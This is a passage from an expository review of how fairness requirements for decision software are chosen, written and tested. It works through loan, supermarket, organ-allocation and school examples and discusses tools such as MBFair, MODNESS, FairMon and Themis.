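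If the penalties are twelve months apart and the false positive rates differ by 20 percentage points, harmless black defendants serve on average 2.4 months more than harmless white ones. Deborah Hellman similarly argues that calibration concerns what a decision maker should believe, while fairness concerns what they do. She prefers to compare the groups' ratios of false positives to false negatives, because a difference suggests that the decision maker weighs the two kinds of mistake differently for each group. The bank would pass her test, because it makes as many bad loans as wrongful refusals in each group.

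In their general arguments, both sides give too little weight to the consequences of a mistake. When a mistake means prison, it seems that a requirement should first control an innocent person's chance of suffering it. The case for equal opportunity is stronger when a mistake means missing out on help. Criscuolo, Salnitri and Martinenghi (2026) tested eleven group metrics on health data in *FAIR-CARE* and also hold that none is best in every setting.

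Ramadan and colleagues present COMPAS as an example of what can happen when developers lack a well-specified fairness requirement. If courts had required equal error rates before buying the program, they would have learned then that Northpointe could not provide both equal error rates and predictive parity. The disagreement over which definition to use would have remained, but the courts could have addressed it before using the scores on defendants.

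### Decision trees for choosing a definition

Several researchers have turned the choice into a series of questions. *Understanding Fairness Requirements for ML-based Software* (Baresi, Criscuolo and Ghezzi, 2023) presents a decision tree with six questions for choosing among twelve fairness metrics.

The first choice in the tree is whether past knowledge, such as records of who repaid, is relevant. If it is not, the remaining definitions are those based on the predictions and on attributes that may legitimately influence them. If it is, the user chooses whether to focus on wrong predictions, correct ones or both. A user who focuses on wrong predictions then chooses between wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals, and decides how cautious the system should be. A bank that trusts its records and worries mainly about refusing good customers would be left with the definitions that compare wrongful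 refusals.

The paper calls its assessment of the tree preliminary. The experiments used the German Credit dataset, a standard benchmark of 1,000 loan records. Such data can show how software scores on a metric, but not whether a loan officer would understand the questions or whether applicants would accept the answer.

Criscuolo, Martinenghi and Huang later added a branch for definitions based on cause and effect. A user reaches counterfactual fairness by answering that they want to modify the predictions, add causal relations and analyse individuals. These questions are about a method of analysis, and a bank would learn little from them about why it might want the definition. The extended tree has not yet been validated in real use.

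*Towards Engineering AI Software for Fairness* (Lazo, 2020), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, offers a different kind of tree, which divides fairness into 36 norms for the engineer to consider one by one. The norms come largely from research on how people judge decisions at work.

| Dimension | Core question | Examples of norms |
|---|---|---|
| Distributive | Did people get what they deserve or need? | Need, effort, equal opportunity |
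| Procedural | Was the procedure fair? | Consistency, accurate data, a chance to contest the decision |
| Informational | How well did someone explain the decision? | Timely, specific and truthful reasons |
| Interpersonal | How did the process treat people? | Respect, privacy |

This tree covers matters that no metric in the loan example can capture. For example, Lazo applies the norm that people should have some control over the process by requiring that applicants can explain their circumstances in their own words and withdraw an application without harm to their credit rating. He rejects the norm of control over the decision itself, because applicants should not allocate the bank's money.

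Twelve students and researchers tried a prototype on an imaginary loan system. They found it useful, particularly for reflecting on what fairness might involve, but their ratings fell from the earlier tasks to the later ones. Each wrote 3.75 requirements on average, which is few given that there were 36 norms.

### The loan case in one tree

The Delft tree does not select a metric, so Lazo uses the tree from Aequitas, a toolkit for auditing software for bias. His case is a regional bank that receives more than 100 applications a day and wants software to decide them. The head of the loans department feels that the prototype is unfair but cannot say why.

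Lazo first decides that the groups should have equal rates of correct and incorrect decisions rather than equal rates of approval, which rules out demographic parity. He then finds that the bank's records don't show who would have repaid, because the bank has no outcomes for the people it refused. The tree therefore leads him to counterfactual fairness.

A bank that answered the second question differently, by trusting its records, could compare error rates. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) note in *The Possibility of Fairness* that false negatives are a suitable measure when a system provides help. A bank that regards a loan as help would therefore choose equal opportunity, which the lender in the example already satisfies. Whether that lender has a problem thus depends on how much one trusts its records.

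Counterfactual fairness is also harder to implement than its place in the tree suggests. As Criscuolo and colleagues define it, the prediction must not depend on anything that the protected characteristic affects. If being an immigrant affects a person's borrowing record, the bank would have to do without that record or find a way to remove the effect. But Lazo also wants the credit model to be as accurate as possible, and he ranks accuracy above suppressing unwanted bias. The tree does not show how much accuracy the bank should give up, and the missing outcomes would still be missing under this definition.

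### Whether a tree hides a political choice

In the loan case, one person's answer to one question decided which applicants could complain, but a diagram with a definition at the end of each branch can make that judgment look like a technical finding. The design of the tree also limits the possible answers. All the questions in the Milan tree assume that the bank will decide by prediction, so nobody who follows it has to consider offering doubtful applicants a smaller first loan. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* reports a broader worry among some scholars that debates about metrics distract from the unequal conditions that produce the data.

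Ramadan and colleagues make a more practical objection that existing taxonomies for choosing a definition don't account for context. For example, a question about wrongful refusals is worded the same way for a mortgage application and a parole hearing.

Defenders of decision trees reply that the team has to make the choice anyway, and that a tree at least makes it visible to others. *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (2021) presents the Fairness Compass, an interactive tree in which the team can highlight its path and attach its reasoning to each decision. *Explaining how your AI system is fair* (2021) suggests showing this path to users to justify the definition. A refused applicant could then see that the bank distrusted its own records and ask what the bank had done to improve them.

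The reply is convincing if the bank publishes its path through the tree and names who gave each answer. Otherwise, the tree makes an internal decision look rigorous. The 2021 proposal also assumes that a commonly accepted tree will soon exist, which seems optimistic because the people who would have to accept it disagree about fairness.

Publishing the path lets applicants object only after the bank has chosen. Some researchers have instead asked people outside the field to choose. In *I think this is fair* (2025), participants used a prototype to select features such as age or gender in a credit-rating system, match each with a metric, and set the largest gap they would tolerate. They then ranked their choices, which made them confront the trade-offs.

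*Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) used the same scenario with 18 people who had no training in AI. The researchers recruited them through a university's public postings and social media. Twelve had been approved for a loan before and five had no experience of loans, so the group probably included few people lenders had rejected.

### Allowing small differences

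The impossibility result applies to exact equality, which few requirements need. Bell and colleagues argue that a difference of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points may be acceptable, depending on the use. They show, through analysis and experiments on five real datasets, that allowing a small margin often leaves many possible models with nearly equal false positives, false negatives and predictive value across groups. A team can check whether a solution is possible in principle using only the base rates and its chosen margins. In their experiments, solutions were often easier to find when the organisation had fewer places or loans to give out.

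The loan example is a hard case because the groups' repayment rates are 30 points apart, but a margin of ten points would still be enough. Suppose the bank approves 53 people from A, of whom 45 repay, and 33 from B, of whom 25 repay.

| Rate | Group A | Group B | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 45/60 = 75% | 25/30 = 83% | 8 |
| False positive rate | 8/40 = 20% | 8/70 = 11% | 9 |
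| Predictive value | 45/53 = 85% | 25/33 = 76% | 9 |

The bank still makes 164 correct decisions out of 200. It can find a model that behaves like this only if its data allow it. It may also need a stricter cut-off for A than for B, which the law may forbid. The approval rates, 53 and 33 per cent, are still far apart.

Ten points is a generous margin. If each group had 10,000 applicants who would all repay, it would allow 1,000 more wrongful refusals in one group than in the other. Kleinberg and colleagues' result also limits how far a bank can tighten the margin, because their three conditions can hold almost exactly only if the groups have almost equal base rates or the predictions are almost perfect. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites experiments on 18 datasets to argue that the theory overstates practical conflicts. That may be true on average, but a team still has to calculate what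 is possible for its own groups and ask the people who would bear the remaining difference whether they consider it small.

*Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder, 2022) describes a compromise between definitions. Its method, developed at LinkedIn, adjusts a finished model's output to bring it as close as possible to demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity together. The method can certify that no other adjustment of that kind would do better on the combined objective. Someone still has to decide how large a violation of each definition to accept.

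A program can also satisfy several definitions exactly if it passes some cases to a person. For example, it might decide only for a set of applicants in which A and B would repay at the same rate, and leave the rest to a loan officer. The definitions would still conflict across the combined decisions of the program and the officer, so a requirement that covers only the program would not address the conflict.

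A bank that adopts one definition can still calculate the others. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* warns that reporting a single metric can hide the trade-off practitioners most need to see. If the bank in the example reported only its true positive rates, its directors would see 80 per cent for both groups and might never learn that the bank approves applicants from A twice as often.

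## Writing a fairness requirement that can be tested

A bank that has chosen a definition of fairness still has to turn it into a requirement that a tester can apply. Written guidance seldom states requirements in that form. In the blog posts and reports that Nguyen and colleagues studied, 18 passages defined fairness requirements by context, ethics or norms, while eight used a statistical criterion such as equal true positive rates. One reason, according to Magalhães and colleagues, is that knowledge about fairness is scattered across law, ethics and engineering, so the requirements are often too vague to verify.

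### Repairing a vague requirement

Ramadan and colleagues criticise the requirement that a loan system treat applicants fairly "regardless of their financial background". They list four things that such a requirement should specify: the people it protects, the protected characteristics, the data that the bank can justify using even if a protected group suffers, and the notion of fairness. They do not rewrite the example, but their list is enough to do so in stages.

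The word "applicants" could mean everyone who opens the form or only those who submit it. Suppose the bank decides to protect everyone who submits an application for a personal loan. It then replaces "financial background", which the law does not generally protect, with ethnicity. The requirement now reads:

*The system must treat people who apply for a personal loan fairly regardless of their ethnicity.*

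Next, the bank lists the data it can justify. Income and existing debts are easy to defend because they affect whether somebody can repay. The applicant's borrowing record is harder to defend because it puts recent immigrants at a disadvantage, so the bank should keep evidence that it improves the predictions. Postcode stays off the list until somebody shows that the bank needs it. Finally, the bank replaces "fairly" with equal opportunity:

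*Among people who apply for a personal loan and would repay it, the share who receive one must be the same in every ethnic group. The system may use income, existing debts and borrowing record.*

These two sentences can conflict. If using the borrowing record leads the bank to refuse more immigrants who would have repaid, the bank's lawyer will cite the second sentence to answer critics who cite the first. Ramadan and colleagues' wording supports the lawyer, since it allows the use of justified data "even if such use results in discrimination". If the bank wants the first sentence to take priority, it has to add that permission to use an item does not excuse unequal results.

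### What a tester still needs

A tester could not start work with this version, because the bank has yet to make six decisions.

A fairness requirement for lending has to specify the stage at which the tester counts an approval. The scoring program may recommend a refusal, a loan officer may overrule it, and the applicant may then reject the interest rate. Because the requirement concerns what happens to people, it makes sense to count the bank's final decision. The bank should also keep the program's recommendations to find out at which stage a gap in approval rates between groups arises.

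The requirement also needs to define the population. Leaving out incomplete forms can exclude recent immigrants if the form asks for a ten-year address history that they cannot supply. The population also includes refused applicants, and nobody knows which of them would have repaid. The bank could lend to a small random sample of people it would otherwise refuse, and use their repayments to estimate how many of the rest would have repaid.

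The threshold is the largest gap the bank will accept. A test for exact equality would be useless, since chance alone produces small gaps. Suppose the bank allows a gap of five percentage points.

The period over which a requirement is tested matters because a gap between groups can come and go. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) applied a monitoring tool to the Google Play Store's decisions on reported content in December 2025. The share of decisions that the store automated stayed above 90 per cent for Italian and English. For German, it came close to 100 per cent at weekends but often fell below 80 per cent on weekdays. A tester who looked only at Sundays would have found little difference between the languages.

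A bank also has to allow for the time it takes to learn whether loans are repaid. If "repay" means that no payment is more than 90 days late in the first two years, the figures for loans made in 2027 will not be complete until the end of 2029 at the earliest. The bank therefore also needs an earlier warning sign, such as monthly approval rates, although these cannot show whether it meets an equal-opportunity requirement.

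A small sample can make the test meaningless. In the earlier loan example, 60 people in group A and 30 in group B would have repaid, and the bank approved 80 per cent of each. With so few people, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap is about 18 points either way, so the result is weak evidence of whether the gap is within a five-point limit. Narrowing the interval to five points either way requires about 490 people in each group who would have repaid. Only 30 per cent of applicants in group B would repay, so the bank would need more than 1,600 applicants from that group. It would need even more because it has to estimate whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

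Someone must also decide whether the tester has to prove a breach or the bank has to prove compliance. If the system passes unless the tester proves a breach, the smallest ethnic groups get the least protection, because there are too few people in them to prove one. If the bank has to prove that the gap is within the limit, then to have an 80 per cent chance of passing, even when the true gap is zero, it needs about 1,350 people in each group who would repay. A bank with fewer can combine several years of data or accept weaker proof, but the requirement should specify which.

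Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. If a bank ran twelve independent monthly tests, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, it would have a 46 per cent chance of at least one in a year. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) describes monitors that update their estimate after every observation. Some give an error bound that holds at all times simultaneously, while others give a weaker guarantee that holds only for each moment considered separately. A bank that intends to act on the first alarm needs a bound that holds at all times simultaneously.

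Finally, the requirement must state what happens if the software fails to meet it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides the work of overseeing software that assesses job applicants from videos. Some staff watch for problems with individuals, such as an accent the software handles badly. Others follow the ratings of different groups over time, and compliance staff judge whether a reported problem really concerns fairness. This makes clear who reports to whom, but applicants also need protection while the staff investigate. The bank could stop issuing automatic refusals until the investigation is finished.

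With these decisions made, the requirement takes up a small table.

| Element | The bank's entry |
|---|---|
| People protected | Everyone who submits an application for a personal loan |
| Protected characteristic | Ethnicity |
| Justified data | Income, existing debts, borrowing record; their use does not excuse a breach |
| Notion of fairness | Equal opportunity |
| Decision point | The bank's final decision |
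| Population | Online, branch and broker applications, including incomplete ones; a random sample of loans to people otherwise refused |
| Threshold | Five percentage points between any two groups |
| Period | Decisions in one calendar year, with two years to observe repayment |
| Sample | At least 1,350 people per group who would repay, combining years if necessary |
| On failure | Loan officers review every refusal; the head of lending reports to the board within 30 days |

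### Who chooses the threshold

Someone with authority over lending should set the five-point margin, not the programmer or the tester. Any margin permits extra wrongful refusals in one group, and whoever sets it decides how many are acceptable. A tester who set it would also be choosing the standard for their own test.

Experts should not decide alone how large a gap the requirement allows. A statistician can say how small a gap the bank could detect, and a lawyer can say what a court might tolerate, but neither can say how much unequal treatment applicants should accept. Applicants may well want a stricter limit than the bank does. Participants in *I think this is fair* did not agree on particular thresholds, but they consistently set strict ones, and they tolerated less unfairness where they saw more harm. Some first demanded perfect equality, then relaxed that demand when they considered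 what was feasible.

The bank's senior management should therefore choose the threshold and sign it, because they can change the lending policy and have to answer for it. They also have an interest in a loose threshold, which costs them less. As a safeguard, a panel of applicants, including refused ones, could propose a threshold first, and the managers could be required to explain in writing any decision to exceed it.

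A panel may also ask for requirements that aren't thresholds. The 18 people in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* produced 47 criteria, including 18 new measures of whether the procedure was fair. Some such criteria are easy to test without statistics. For example, a tester can check whether every refusal letter gives a reason and a telephone number.

### Templates, knowledge graphs and modelling languages

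Engineers often write requirements with sentence templates, which combine fixed words with blanks. Ramadan and colleagues plan to adapt a well-known set called MASTER, or Rupp templates, to fairness. A template for the bank's requirement might read:

*Among [people] who [condition], the share who receive [outcome] at [decision point] must not differ between [groups] by more than [threshold] over [period].*

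An engineer who has not thought about the period will see that its blank is empty. But a template does not ensure good entries, and somebody in a hurry can write "a reasonable amount" where the threshold belongs. This template would also not cover the refusal letter, so a team needs other templates for procedures.

The adapted template is part of a larger plan by Ramadan and colleagues to store knowledge about fairness in knowledge graphs, which are networks of concepts and the relations between them. One graph would hold general ideas and legal constraints, and another would hold facts about a field such as lending. A component called FairReq would use the graphs to help an engineer fill in the template. Another, FairCheck, would link the finished requirement to design diagrams and code, look for violations and generate tests. The plan was inspired by work in security, where researchers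 have used a similar graph to update requirements when someone discovers a weakness in an encryption algorithm.

As of the 2025 paper, neither component was a tested tool. In the example of a design check, a loan system sends applicants with incomes above 5,000 to one model and everyone else to another. If income is a proxy for age, FairCheck would flag the branch as possible discrimination. But income is also the clearest example of data that a lender can justify using. If the check flags every use of a proxy, engineers will soon ignore it, so FairCheck would need access to the list of justified data and the reasons behind it. The check also treats the models as black boxes, so it could not detect if one of them approves fewer creditworthy people from some groups.

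*How fair are we?* (d'Aloisio, Di Sipio and colleagues, 2024) describes MODNESS, a modelling language that already generates working tests. The user first defines bias in general terms by naming the sensitive characteristic, the groups and the favourable outcome. For a particular dataset, the user then identifies the relevant columns, chooses or builds a metric, and sets its ideal value and a tolerance. MODNESS turns these definitions into a Python program that prints "Biased" or "Fair".

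On the German Credit data, with an ideal gap of 0 and a tolerance of 0.2, the program measured a gap of 0.25 between men and women in equal opportunity and printed "Biased". After an algorithm adjusted the data, the gap was 0.05 and the program printed "Fair". The original data would also have passed with a tolerance of 0.3, so the result depends on the tolerance the user chooses. D'Aloisio and colleagues acknowledge that MODNESS does not yet guide users through such choices.

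The language's main advantage is that users can define their own metrics, which most of the 23 earlier approaches in the paper's comparison do not allow. In one example, the software recommends code libraries to programmers and may neglect unpopular ones. The metric is the share of highly ranked libraries that are unpopular, with an ideal value of 1 and a tolerance of 0.2. The published program adds the tolerance to the ideal value instead of subtracting it, so it prints "Biased" unless the share reaches 1.2. No software can pass this test, because a share cannot exceed 1. A sensible test would accept any share of 0.8 or more.

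The evaluation did not expose this error, because the measured share was 0.29 and would have failed either test. The ideal value of 1 is also strange, since software would have to give high ranks only to unpopular libraries to reach it. Verification might catch the wrong sign, but validation is needed to find out that nobody would want the result.

FairMon users write a condition that should trigger a warning, and the tool evaluates it on a running system as new decisions arrive. Baumeister and colleagues added operators for probabilities to an existing monitoring language, which cut part of a rule for the COMPAS data from 30 lines to 13. The shorter notation should make mistakes easier to spot, but it does not prevent them. The paper's one-line example of equalised odds compares only people whose true outcome is negative, which is half of the definition.

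The tool also lets users supply a prior, an assumed rate that steadies the estimate when there is little data. Suppose the bank approves 48 of 60 creditworthy people in A and 15 of 30 in B, which is a gap of 30 points. If it assumes a rate of 80 per cent and gives this assumption the weight of 100 people, the usual formula yields

A: (80 + 48) / (100 + 60) = 80%
B: (80 + 15) / (100 + 30) = 73%.

The gap has shrunk to seven points. Some smoothing is reasonable with so few people, but this prior assumes that the bank treats both groups equally. Whoever approves the threshold should also approve the prior.

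### Priority hours at a supermarket

Several fairness requirements often apply to the same system, and satisfying one may break another. The pandemic supermarket in *On Adaptive Fairness in Software Systems* has four:

1. Shoppers have equal access to items.
2. Elderly shoppers have higher priority from 10 a.m. to 1 p.m. on working days.
3. Nobody buys more than 20 items per trip.
4. Shoppers can buy health-related items without restriction.

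The supermarket adds the priority hours because people with poor connections or little experience of online shopping struggle to get in. It adds the 20-item limit when stock runs low, and the government then asks it to exempt health items.

Farahani and colleagues arrange these in a goal model. At its lowest level, each requirement becomes precise enough to run, in the form of a tuple:

(stakeholder, policy, resource).

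The stakeholders include both those who asked for the requirement and those it affects. The policy consists of a rule, which is a set of conditions, and an action. The resource is the data that the policy works on, such as the shopper's details or the order. For the priority hours, the supermarket is the stakeholder that sets the requirement, while shoppers and the government feel its effects. The rule is

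10 < time < 13 and age < 65.

When both conditions hold, the software in the model can either remove the item from the shopper's basket or redirect the shopper out of the online shop.

The supermarket asked for priority for older shoppers, but the requirement as written bans everyone under 65. Under a priority rule, a 40-year-old would only have to wait until older people had finished, whereas the ban stops her from shopping at 11 a.m. even if nobody else is using the site. The requirement also drops the words "working days", so the ban applies at weekends too. It can also disadvantage older people. A woman of 50 who uses her own account to order for her father, because he finds the website difficult, can no longer do so during the hours meant to help people like him.

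Each step in this translation looks reasonable. "Elderly" needs an age, "priority" needs an action, and blocking people is easier to program than managing a queue. A tester who compared the program with the rule would find nothing wrong. To detect the change, somebody has to compare the rule with what the supermarket wanted, preferably by working through cases like the woman and her father with the people concerned. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) proposes keeping links between stakeholders' values and the operational requirements. Such links would help a reviewer find the original aim and the rule, but the reviewer would still have to notice that they differ.

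A more faithful version might be:

*From 10 a.m. to 1 p.m. on working days, when shoppers are queuing, the system admits people aged 65 or over, and people ordering for them, before others.*

Ramadan and colleagues object that requirements from this method stay at the level of goals and may be subjective and uncertain. This objection does not quite fit the supermarket case, where the rule about age and time is precise enough to run.

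The four requirements also conflict with each other. Priority hours contradict equal access. A shopper who wants 25 health items breaks the 20-item limit but has a right to them under the exemption. A 50-year-old who needs medicine at 11 a.m. has the same right, but the priority rule keeps her out.

Farahani and colleagues propose that software look for such conflicts by following the links in the model. Two requirements may conflict if they use the same resource or affect overlapping groups of stakeholders. To apply the priority rule, the software compares the two actions. Removing an item changes the order, which the health exemption also uses. Expelling the shopper affects only the shopper's record, which no other satisfied requirement uses, so Farahani and colleagues call expulsion the "safest option".

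Expulsion is the worse option for the shopper, who then cannot buy medicine or anything else, so it breaks the health exemption completely. The method looks for shared data, so it misses this conflict, which lies in what happens to the shopper. It can still produce a useful list of possible conflicts for people to examine. They might decide that health items do not count towards the limit and that anyone may enter at any time to buy them. Writing that decision down gives the tester an order of precedence, which the four original requirements lack.

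The 20-item limit shows why requirements may need an end date. Farahani and colleagues observe that it can make access fairer during a shortage but discriminate if it outlasts the shortage. A family of six reaches 20 items much sooner than a person living alone, and once the shelves are full there is no reason to limit what the family buys.

### Conflicts with privacy and security

Priority hours require the supermarket to know each shopper's age, which some shoppers would rather not give. Conflicts between fairness and privacy, such as this one, can be hard to see when the requirements are in different documents. In *A Semi-Automated BPMN-based Framework for Detecting Conflicts*, Ramadan, Strüber and colleagues look for them in process models, which are diagrams of the steps an organisation follows and the data that passes between them. Analysts label the steps with requirements, and a program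 searches the diagram for anti-patterns, which are combinations known to cause conflicts.

The main example is a hospital system that decides which patient receives a donated organ. The fairness label on this step has much the same elements as the loan requirement. It protects patients, forbids differences based on whether their insurance is public or private, and allows the use of age and medical history. It requires individual fairness and sets a threshold of 0.5 for how closely other data can correlate with insurance type before it counts as a proxy. Domain experts have to choose the threshold and the measure of correlation. These choices suit experts better than deciding how large a gap is acceptable, but they still affect who gets an organ.

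Under a privacy label on the same step, the step must not be able to find out whether the patient's record contains age or insurance type. The two labels conflict because the step needs both: age because the fairness label allows it as a medical consideration, and insurance type to identify which other data are proxies for it.

Depending on the technique, anonymising data may cause a similar problem by hiding the proxies. Two fairness requirements can also conflict. Suppose an insurer may use gender to set a customer's tariff but not her reimbursement rate. If the tariff determines how the insurer calculates the reimbursement, gender affects the reimbursement anyway.

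Only three of the catalogue's 143 anti-patterns involve fairness. The other 140 cover conflicts between privacy and security, such as when patients must be able to fill in a form anonymously but the hospital must be able to prove who wrote it. None pairs fairness with security, though the two seem able to conflict. If a bank's security rules let nobody read applicants' ethnicity, its testers cannot compare ethnic groups. Ramadan and colleagues argue that fairness and security do not conflict, because security controls who can access data while fairness controls how they use it. This seems to overlook that testing for fairness can require access to data.

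Separating the program from its audit can resolve some of these conflicts. The organ program could run without insurance type while the audit uses insurance type to look for proxies, just as a bank can keep ethnicity data in a store that only its testers can open. The diagram would show the program and the audit as two steps with different labels. Age is harder to handle because the program itself needs it.

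When the researchers tried their tool on the hospital model, it found eight of the nine conflicts they had identified by hand. It missed the conflict between fairness and privacy over the organ decision because they had not yet programmed the three fairness anti-patterns. The trial therefore supports the approach for privacy and security but provides no evidence about fairness.

People do poorly at the same task without help. In an experiment with 30 participants, mostly students, 17 per cent correctly identified the definite conflicts in a diagram and 34 per cent the potential ones. Most participants rated the tool's output as helpful when shown screenshots. The experiment did not test whether the tool would help them find more conflicts, and it left out the laborious step of labelling the diagram.

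### Changing the rules after release

Requirements that suited the supermarket in March may be wrong by May. Farahani and colleagues argue that rebuilding the software or asking a person to intervene every time circumstances change is too slow and expensive. They propose "adaptive fairness", in which the software keeps its goal model while it runs. It monitors shoppers and stock, checks whether any requirement has failed, plans a response and carries it out. Their paper demonstrates the models on the invented supermarket but leaves the techniques for adaptation to future work.

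*Values@Runtime* (Bennaceur, Hassett and colleagues, 2023) uses the same cycle but gives the decisions to the user. In its prototype, a shopping app, people state what they value, such as local food or fair trade. One user may count food as local if it comes from the same region, and another if it comes from the same country. The app compares these values with what the person buys, points out mismatches and suggests other products. The user can follow the advice, ignore it or revise the stated values.

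A fairness requirement protects other people from whoever runs the system. If a loan officer keeps approving fewer immigrants than the requirement allows, the bank should not invite him to revise his values to match his behaviour, although that arrangement works well for someone buying their own groceries.

*The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Autili, Memon and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting software negotiate ethical preferences among the people it affects, but only within limits fixed by law and safety rules. For example, a drone that monitors the environment would always obey aviation rules but could trade data quality against the privacy of people living nearby. Designers would specify how the system collects and updates preferences rather than the preferences themselves.

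Those outer limits protect less against discrimination than they seem to, because the law largely lets the bank decide how to define fairness and how large a gap to allow. These choices would fall into the negotiable area, where the software could loosen the threshold from five points to eight without clearly breaking a law.

Software should not revise its own fairness rules without human oversight. A system that can change the threshold can always pass its test. Applicants would not know which rule applied to them, and nobody would have approved the change. The planner that rated expulsion as the safest option is a warning of what could happen, and in that case a programmer at least had the chance to question it before release. Automatic correction is risky even when the threshold stays fixed. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) distinguishes monitoring, which estimates how fair a system is, from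 enforcement, in which the system intervenes to keep fairness within a target range. A lending program might enforce fairness by lowering the pass mark for one ethnic group, which could be unlawful.

A supermarket cannot call a meeting every time a queue forms, but people can approve several rules in advance, along with the conditions for switching between them. The supermarket could decide that priority hours begin when the average wait exceeds 20 minutes and end when it falls below five. The software could then respond within seconds, and a tester could check every switch against the written conditions. Changes to the age limit, the protected groups or the definition of priority would still need a named person's approval. The arrangement could lapse after 30 days unless that person renewed it, so that an emergency rule would not become permanent because everyone forgot about it.

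## Testing whether a system meets its fairness requirement

The supermarket could test its switching rules by comparing a log of waiting times with the written conditions. Testing for discrimination takes more work, and the method depends on whether the requirement concerns how one person is treated or the pattern of decisions across groups.

| Check | What the tester needs | Requirement it can decide |
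|---|---|---|
| Design check | A detailed diagram of the decision rules | No rule makes the decision depend on a protected characteristic or a listed proxy |
| Generated test | A program that runs | Changing only a protected characteristic does not change the decision |
| Statistical check | Many decisions, and the group each person belongs to | Approval or error rates differ between groups by no more than a stated amount |

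The bank's requirement allows a five-point gap in equal opportunity, so it needs a statistical check. A design check or generated test can find faults that would cause a gap, but neither can measure the gap.

### Checking the design

*MBFair* presents a method for finding discrimination in designs drawn in UML, a standard notation for software diagrams. Ramadan's doctoral thesis, *Data Protection Assurance by Design* (2020), demonstrates the method on an imaginary school. Students can join the basketball team if they are at least 170 cm tall and not overweight. The school gives scholarships to students with outstanding results who belong to at least one team, and basketball is the only team in the model. Neither rule mentions gender, but height is a proxy for it.

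The engineer marks the protected characteristics, the sensitive decision and the data the school can justify using. The method then produces claims in temporal logic, a notation for describing what happens as a program runs. A model checker tests each claim by exploring every state the design can reach.

| Claim | Taller students | Shorter students |
|---|---|---|
| The student can receive a scholarship | True | False |
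| The student can fail to receive one | True | True |

The result "False" shows that height affects the scholarship. The model checker also lists the steps that produced this result, and they lead back to the basketball rule. An engineer who read only the scholarship rule could easily have missed the connection.

The thesis has a questionable rule for judging the results. A design passes only if one outcome is possible for both taller and shorter students and the other outcome is possible for neither. Suppose the school stops requiring team membership for scholarships but keeps the height rule for basketball. Students of any height could then win or miss a scholarship, depending on their results, and the design would fail even though height no longer mattered. Requiring the same outcomes to be possible for both groups would fix this, but it could miss a school that asks only shorter students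 for a reference, since they could still win. Individual fairness requires comparing two students who differ only in height, rather than comparing what is possible for each group.

The engineer can get the list of proxies from experts or calculate it from past data. Ramadan measures how uncertain someone would still be about a student's gender after learning another fact, on a scale from 0 to 1, and treats the fact as a proxy if the result is below 0.5. Height scores 0.39 in the example data. However, the 0.5 limit does not work for small minorities. If 5 per cent of applicants belong to an ethnic group, the uncertainty about whether an applicant belongs to it is only 0.29 before learning anything else, so even the result of a coin toss would count as a proxy.

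Outstanding results and height both score 0.39, so they are equally strong proxies for gender. The method produces no claims about outstanding results because the school has marked them as justified, so marking an attribute as justified by mistake can hide discrimination.

People need help with this kind of analysis. In a user study, *MBFair* found a 46 per cent chance that analysts working by hand would overlook real discrimination. But Ramadan and colleagues acknowledge that MBFair handles only if-then-else decisions, not machine learning. In the thesis's loan example, the method could check whether two applicants would both reach the risk-analysis program, but it had to assume that the program was fair. In a bank that uses machine learning, most of the discrimination could arise inside that program.

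Other tools examine the learned model directly. Biswas and Rajan's *Fairify* uses a solver, a program that reasons about logical constraints, to verify individual fairness in neural networks. VeriVITAL's *Fairness Verification (FairNNV)* offers guarantees for every input within stated bounds, which no finite set of tests can provide. Even a complete proof of individual fairness would not determine the bank's approval rates, because these also depend on who applies.

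### Generating test cases

*Fairness Testing*, a 2017 paper by Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, introduced Themis, a tool that treats a program as a black box and runs experiments on it.

1. It makes up a random application that fits a description of valid inputs, and runs the program.
2. It changes the protected characteristic to each of its other possible values, keeps everything else the same, and runs the program again.
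3. If any of the decisions differ, it counts the application as a case of discrimination.
4. It repeats these steps until the margin of error is small enough.

The share of applications it counts is the causal discrimination score. With r applications and a score of p, the margin of error is

z × √(p(1 − p)/r),

where z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. If the decision changes for 120 of 1,000 applications, the score is 12 per cent, give or take two points. The tester does not need to know which applicants deserve a loan, because two different decisions for the same application are enough to show a fault.

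Themis also calculates a group discrimination score, the highest approval rate in any group minus the lowest. If a program approves 65 per cent of purple applicants and 23 per cent of green ones, the score is 42 per cent. This score can miss discrimination. Brun and Meliou give the example of a lender that approves only green applicants in Europe and only purple ones in Asia. The two policies can cancel out, so the group score is zero while the causal score is 100 per cent.

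The original experiment tested 20 versions of eight systems, trained on census or credit data. Earlier researchers had designed twelve of them to avoid discrimination. One of these was a decision tree that predicted whether people had high incomes. Its designers had trained it to treat men and women equally, and its group score for gender was only 0.52 per cent. But its causal score was 11.27 per cent for gender and 38.40 per cent for race. When Themis could change gender, race and marital status together, the prediction changed for 77.2 per cent of the made-up people.

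Small differences in these results mean little. Galhotra and colleagues prove that the causal score can never be lower than the group score, but in seven pairs of their published figures it is lower, by up to 1.7 points. This is probably because Themis estimated both scores from samples.

The number of combinations of characteristics grows quickly, so Themis skips some of them. If changing race alone alters more decisions than the tester's limit allows, changing race and age together must do so too, so Themis doesn't test that pair. Skipping these combinations reduced the number of causal tests by a factor of 148 on average. A few extreme cases raise that average, and the geometric mean is 26.

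With random inputs, Themis probably could not have detected the discrimination in Amazon's delivery areas, although Galhotra and colleagues write that it could have detected this discrimination before release. Nobody has shown that Amazon used race, and if it did not, changing a neighbourhood's race in the input would not have changed the result. Generating race and Prime membership independently would also have removed the correlation that made one a proxy for the other. Themis would have needed real data about the neighbourhoods. It can calculate scores from such data, but the experiment did not test this.

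Random inputs also include implausible people, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job. The 38.40 per cent is therefore a share of possible inputs, and the share of real people whose result depends on race could be much higher or lower. Later tools choose inputs more deliberately. In *Automatic Fairness Testing of Machine Learning Models*, for example, the tester writes the requirement in a formal language, and verification software searches for inputs likely to violate it.

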